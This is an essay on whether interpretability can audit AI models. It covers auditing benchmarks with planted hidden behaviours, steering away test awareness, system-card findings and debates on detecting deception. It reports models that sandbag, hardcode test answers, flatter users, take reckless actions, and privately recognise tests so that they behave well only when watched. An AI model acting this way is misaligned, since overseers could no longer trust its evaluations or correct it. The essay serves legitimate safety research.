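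Some of the winners made good use of interpretability tools. But the winners received the weights and the training data together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. A team could also search the data for signs of the objective without understanding anything inside the network. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the auditors lost a later game about models that deliberately underperform in tests. They classified one of five models correctly at first, and two of five with more powerful methods.

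Human teams are scarce and can't repeat a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to reveal it.

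The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without using the model's internals. This tool used another AI model to write many passages of text, which the model under investigation then continued.

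Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did less well. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by nearly four points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they sometimes helped a lot. For one model that was biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from one of 16 runs to eight by drawing its attention to features about regulation and criticism of government. With two black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, the agent succeeded in 15 runs.

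In other cases the agent had useful evidence but failed to connect it to the fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Checking a guess is often easy, but an auditor has to think of it first.

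These results count against the assumption that tools will be ready in time, since the agent was newer and generally more capable than the model it examined. Real audits could also be harder, because training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave traces that are easy to read, while a fault that developed during ordinary training might be more diffuse. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. However, a stronger agent might make better use of the same tools.

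Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, a newer method, give auditors plain text instead of features. One language model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and a second rebuilds the activity from that description. If the rebuilt activity is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation that made it put chocolate into every recipe and ask for tips. According to Noqta, agents with the new tool identified hidden motivations 12 to 15 per cent of the time in an auditing benchmark, compared with under 3 per cent for other methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that the agents could sometimes succeed without the model's training data. Despite the large relative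 gain, an auditor who misses at least 85 per cent of cases can't clear a model for release.

The text is also harder to trust than it looks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, objects that readers can't trace which part of the activity led to a given explanation, and that the describing model can invent thoughts the other model never had. An accurate reconstruction of the activity doesn't show that every detail in the text is true, because nine accurate details might be enough for a good reconstruction even if a tenth is invented.

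### Internal evidence in system cards

Companies have begun to use evidence from inside the models they release, and to report it in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. The clearest success came in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the model showed no misalignment in Anthropic's existing tests. It had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

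Anthropic's researchers looked for a direction that represented being tested. They compared the model's activity on a pair of prompts, one that suggested a test and one that didn't. For example, if the activity is (3, 1, 4) on the first and (1, 1, 3) on the second, the difference is (2, 0, 1). Subtracting that difference from the activity should make the model behave more as if nobody were testing it. When the researchers did this with the real model, misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent.

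The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, but this simple method worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders. This is good evidence that some benefits come long before full understanding. The exact figure is less certain, because some of the 8 per cent may come from the disruption caused by changing the model's activity. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help show how much.

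Later cards report the same problem. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, internal evidence suggested that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of audit transcripts. It also occasionally reasoned, without writing this down, about how a grader would score its work. Noqta reports that during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders found unspoken suspicion of a test in 16 per cent of tasks involving destructive code and 26 per cent of prompts from a coding benchmark. Anthropic found such suspicion in less than 1 per cent of real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. If those figures are accurate, the model can often tell a test from real use, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it appears.

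Internal evidence can also help explain misbehaviour that researchers have already seen. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. It is therefore less likely that the model acted out of ignorance of the rules, which suggests that teaching it more rules would not be enough.

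Most of these findings involve ideas that researchers already had reason to look for, such as being tested, breaking a rule or pleasing a grader, so they don't rule out other dangerous tendencies in the model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic's assessment of that model underestimates its awareness of tests, and that monitoring its written reasoning misses anything it doesn't write down. The post argues that some of the assessment's conclusions are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

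### A race against capability

If interpretability is useful only up to a certain level of capability, researchers have to develop it before systems pass that level. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this as a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI that would be highly likely to find problems such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. He said he would bet strongly that researchers could achieve this within five to ten years.

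He also thought that systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his dates, the brain scan would come between 2030 and 2035, three to nine years after the earliest systems that most need it. He proposed more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China. The controls might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability, but that time alone wouldn't cover even the shortest gap of three years.

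Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That may be a lower standard than the full brain scan, or a more ambitious target than Amodei's forecast. The benchmark results of early 2026 fall well short of the 2027 goal, though they come from outside Anthropic's own audits and the deadline hasn't passed. Amodei also argued that partial progress helps, because each advance makes some problems easier to find. The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports this, since it exposed misbehaviour years before anyone expected a complete scan.

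Google DeepMind's team drew a different conclusion from the same time pressure. It stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering and began to judge its work by success at practical tasks, partly because it took seriously the possibility that AGI was only two to five years away. The team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed by the results. The autoencoders' reconstruction error showed no sign of going away, and the behaviours that matter most now involve long reasoning and many steps of action. In addition, when researchers disable one component of a network, others may take over its work, which makes the component look less important than it was.

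If the team is right, Olah's original aim of translating a whole network into readable code won't be achieved in time, but people can still get some safety benefits without it. Critics think the change of direction has drawbacks. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that scientists can rarely predict how their most important discoveries will be used, and gives Newton and Darwin as examples. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if researchers judge every method by whether it beats simpler tools, the methods that survive will be those that improved the scores, whether or not they produced any understanding. Both objections are reasonable for a field that has decades to work, but they matter less if the useful range lasts only a few years.

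### Whether anyone can rule out deception

Amodei's case for looking inside models rests partly on the weakness of other tests. A deceptive model can tell people what they want to hear when they ask about its intentions, but faking its internal activity seems harder. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument but rejects it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He replies that internal tests also fail to meet the standard this argument applies to external ones. He doesn't expect current research on either kind of test to produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems.

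The main difficulty Nanda raises is proving that something is absent. Researchers might find a circuit for deception, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, because they may have missed it. He asks whether they would need to understand 90 per cent of the model, or 99, or 99.99. If a dangerous circuit were equally likely to be anywhere in the model, an auditor who understood 90 per cent would miss it one time in ten. The real risk is probably higher, because the available methods are worst at finding things that are rarely active, and a model might act on a plan to deceive only in rare circumstances.

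To get around this, one reader proposed that if people understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything dangerous in it. Another reader agreed in principle but said that, as far as they knew, explanations covered at most about 20 to 50 per cent of even the small parts of models they addressed. Leaving out the rest can also make the model worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. A reconstruction might also carry over the dangerous part inside features whose labels are slightly wrong.

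A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* offers a more hopeful reply, arguing that a nearly aligned system will either pretend to share human goals or help people correct it, and that each tendency will strengthen over successive generations. Researchers would then need to know only whether deception is high and rising or low and falling, which requires much less coverage than ruling it out. But a falling measurement could also mean that deception was getting harder to detect, so it would be reassuring only if researchers had separate evidence that their detectors still worked on the newer model.

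Other readers discussed whether access to a model's internals might be enough of an advantage to beat a stronger opponent. A person can defeat a superhuman chess program that starts without its queen, and safeguards might provide a similar advantage. Nanda replied that the program had trained for ordinary chess, while a superintelligent system would know about the safeguards and could plan around them. Training with a handicap can greatly reduce its effect. A version of the chess program Leela that specialises in playing without a queen reportedly performs at a rating of 2,000 to 2,700, depending on the time limits, which is enough to beat most people.

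Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several layers of protection. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had been won over by probes, which are simple and need little enough computation to run on a model in use. Even a detector that misses a lot is worth adding if it makes different mistakes from the others. If a monitor of the model's written reasoning misses 20 per cent of sabotage attempts and a probe misses 40 per cent, together they miss 8 per cent if their errors are independent, but 20 per cent if the probe misses every attempt the monitor misses.

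A 2023 forum post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, goes further, arguing that almost anything people want to do with interpretability is probably easier without it. The auditing benchmark supports this on average. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is a counterexample, because the external tests had stopped working and changing the model's internal activity partly repaired them. One reply to Nanda suggests that such cases may become more common because companies heavily train their models to sound friendly and honest. This training may make the outputs of real products less revealing than those of experimental models, and it may affect the products' internal activity less than their outputs.

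### Ahead of people in some areas only

Hubinger's argument treats human level as a single point, before which interpretability works well, but the abilities of 2026 systems are uneven. OpenAI's unreleased model wrote several hundred mathematics manuscripts in a fraction of the time specialists would need to read them, while audits of Anthropic's models found reckless mistakes that a careful employee would avoid. If each ability has its own place on the curve, the range where interpretability works well may already be ending in some areas of mathematics and may not yet have begun in other areas.

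The limit of human comprehension may matter less for safety than it seems, because an auditor looking for deception doesn't need to follow the model's best mathematics. The relevant concepts are mostly about people and rules, such as "this is a test" or "the user wouldn't want this", and a model learns many of them from human writing. Researchers have found usable representations of both kinds in recent models. A system could therefore become superhuman in science while the concepts that reveal its intentions stay familiar, and auditing could then remain useful well beyond human level.

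But a plan can be harmful without involving any of those concepts. A system might design a financial product that was sure to cause a crash for reasons no economist could follow, without representing anything as deception or harm. Reading its intentions would then show nothing wrong. People would need to understand the plan itself, which could be too complicated to judge, as Christiano and colleagues thought the plans for guarding the diamond could be.

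### The amplified overseer

Hubinger doubted that the final decline in the curve was inevitable. He thought it came from assuming that a person reads the network alone. He found it plausible that interpretability would keep rising, or at least level off, for an amplified overseer, a person who can check more with the help of AI systems.

AI help clearly raises the limit when the problem is that there is too much for a person to read. Ten thousand copies of a model, each reading one feature per second, could read all 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary in under an hour. The same job would take one person centuries. Nanda admits that he can't reason well about the effect of "thousands of years" of such work, but he thinks it might produce breakthroughs.

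However, someone would still have to turn 34 million labels into a judgement about the model. The agents in the auditing benchmark had trouble doing this with far less evidence. An assistant could write a summary, but it would then decide what the person didn't need to know. If a concept takes people years to learn, the assistant could teach it or report what follows from it, but only teaching would leave the person with more understanding. If the assistant only reported, the curve might keep rising for the person and machine together while the person understood a smaller and smaller share.

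A person who relies on an AI assistant to explain a superhuman system has to trust the assistant. That assistant may need to be nearly as capable as the system it explains, and may have the same faults. Another AI system could check the assistant, but the person would then have to trust that system too. Errors also accumulate along a chain of checks. If each generation of assistants checks the next, and each check is correct 95 per cent of the time, the chance that ten independent checks are all correct is about 60 per cent.

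Using several assistants helps most if they differ. If two assistants each miss 10 per cent of faults independently, together they will miss only 1 per cent, but if they have the same blind spots, they will still miss 10 per cent. The post on Claude Opus 4.8's system card raises this concern about Anthropic's assessment, in which most of the evaluators came from the same family of models as the system they judged. Their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Companies could exchange evaluators, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If their representations do converge, their mistakes might too.

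People can also rely on an assistant that is weaker than the system it interprets, since they may have better reasons to trust a weaker one. The assistant might have its own limit to what it can understand, though a higher one than people's. That would give researchers more time. If progress is continuous, they might have enough time to check a slightly stronger assistant and repeat the process. After a sudden jump, however, the new system could be too far ahead of the trusted assistant for it to interpret.

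The most promising checks don't require anyone to follow the assistant's reasoning. If the assistant claims that a feature makes a model flatter its users, researchers can suppress the feature and see whether the flattery stops. They can also plant faults in other models and count how many the assistant finds, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. Both methods can expose an assistant that is careless or often wrong. A dishonest one would be harder to catch. The models in recent audits could often tell when they were being tested, and an assistant with the same ability could report every planted fault correctly and still lie about a real one.
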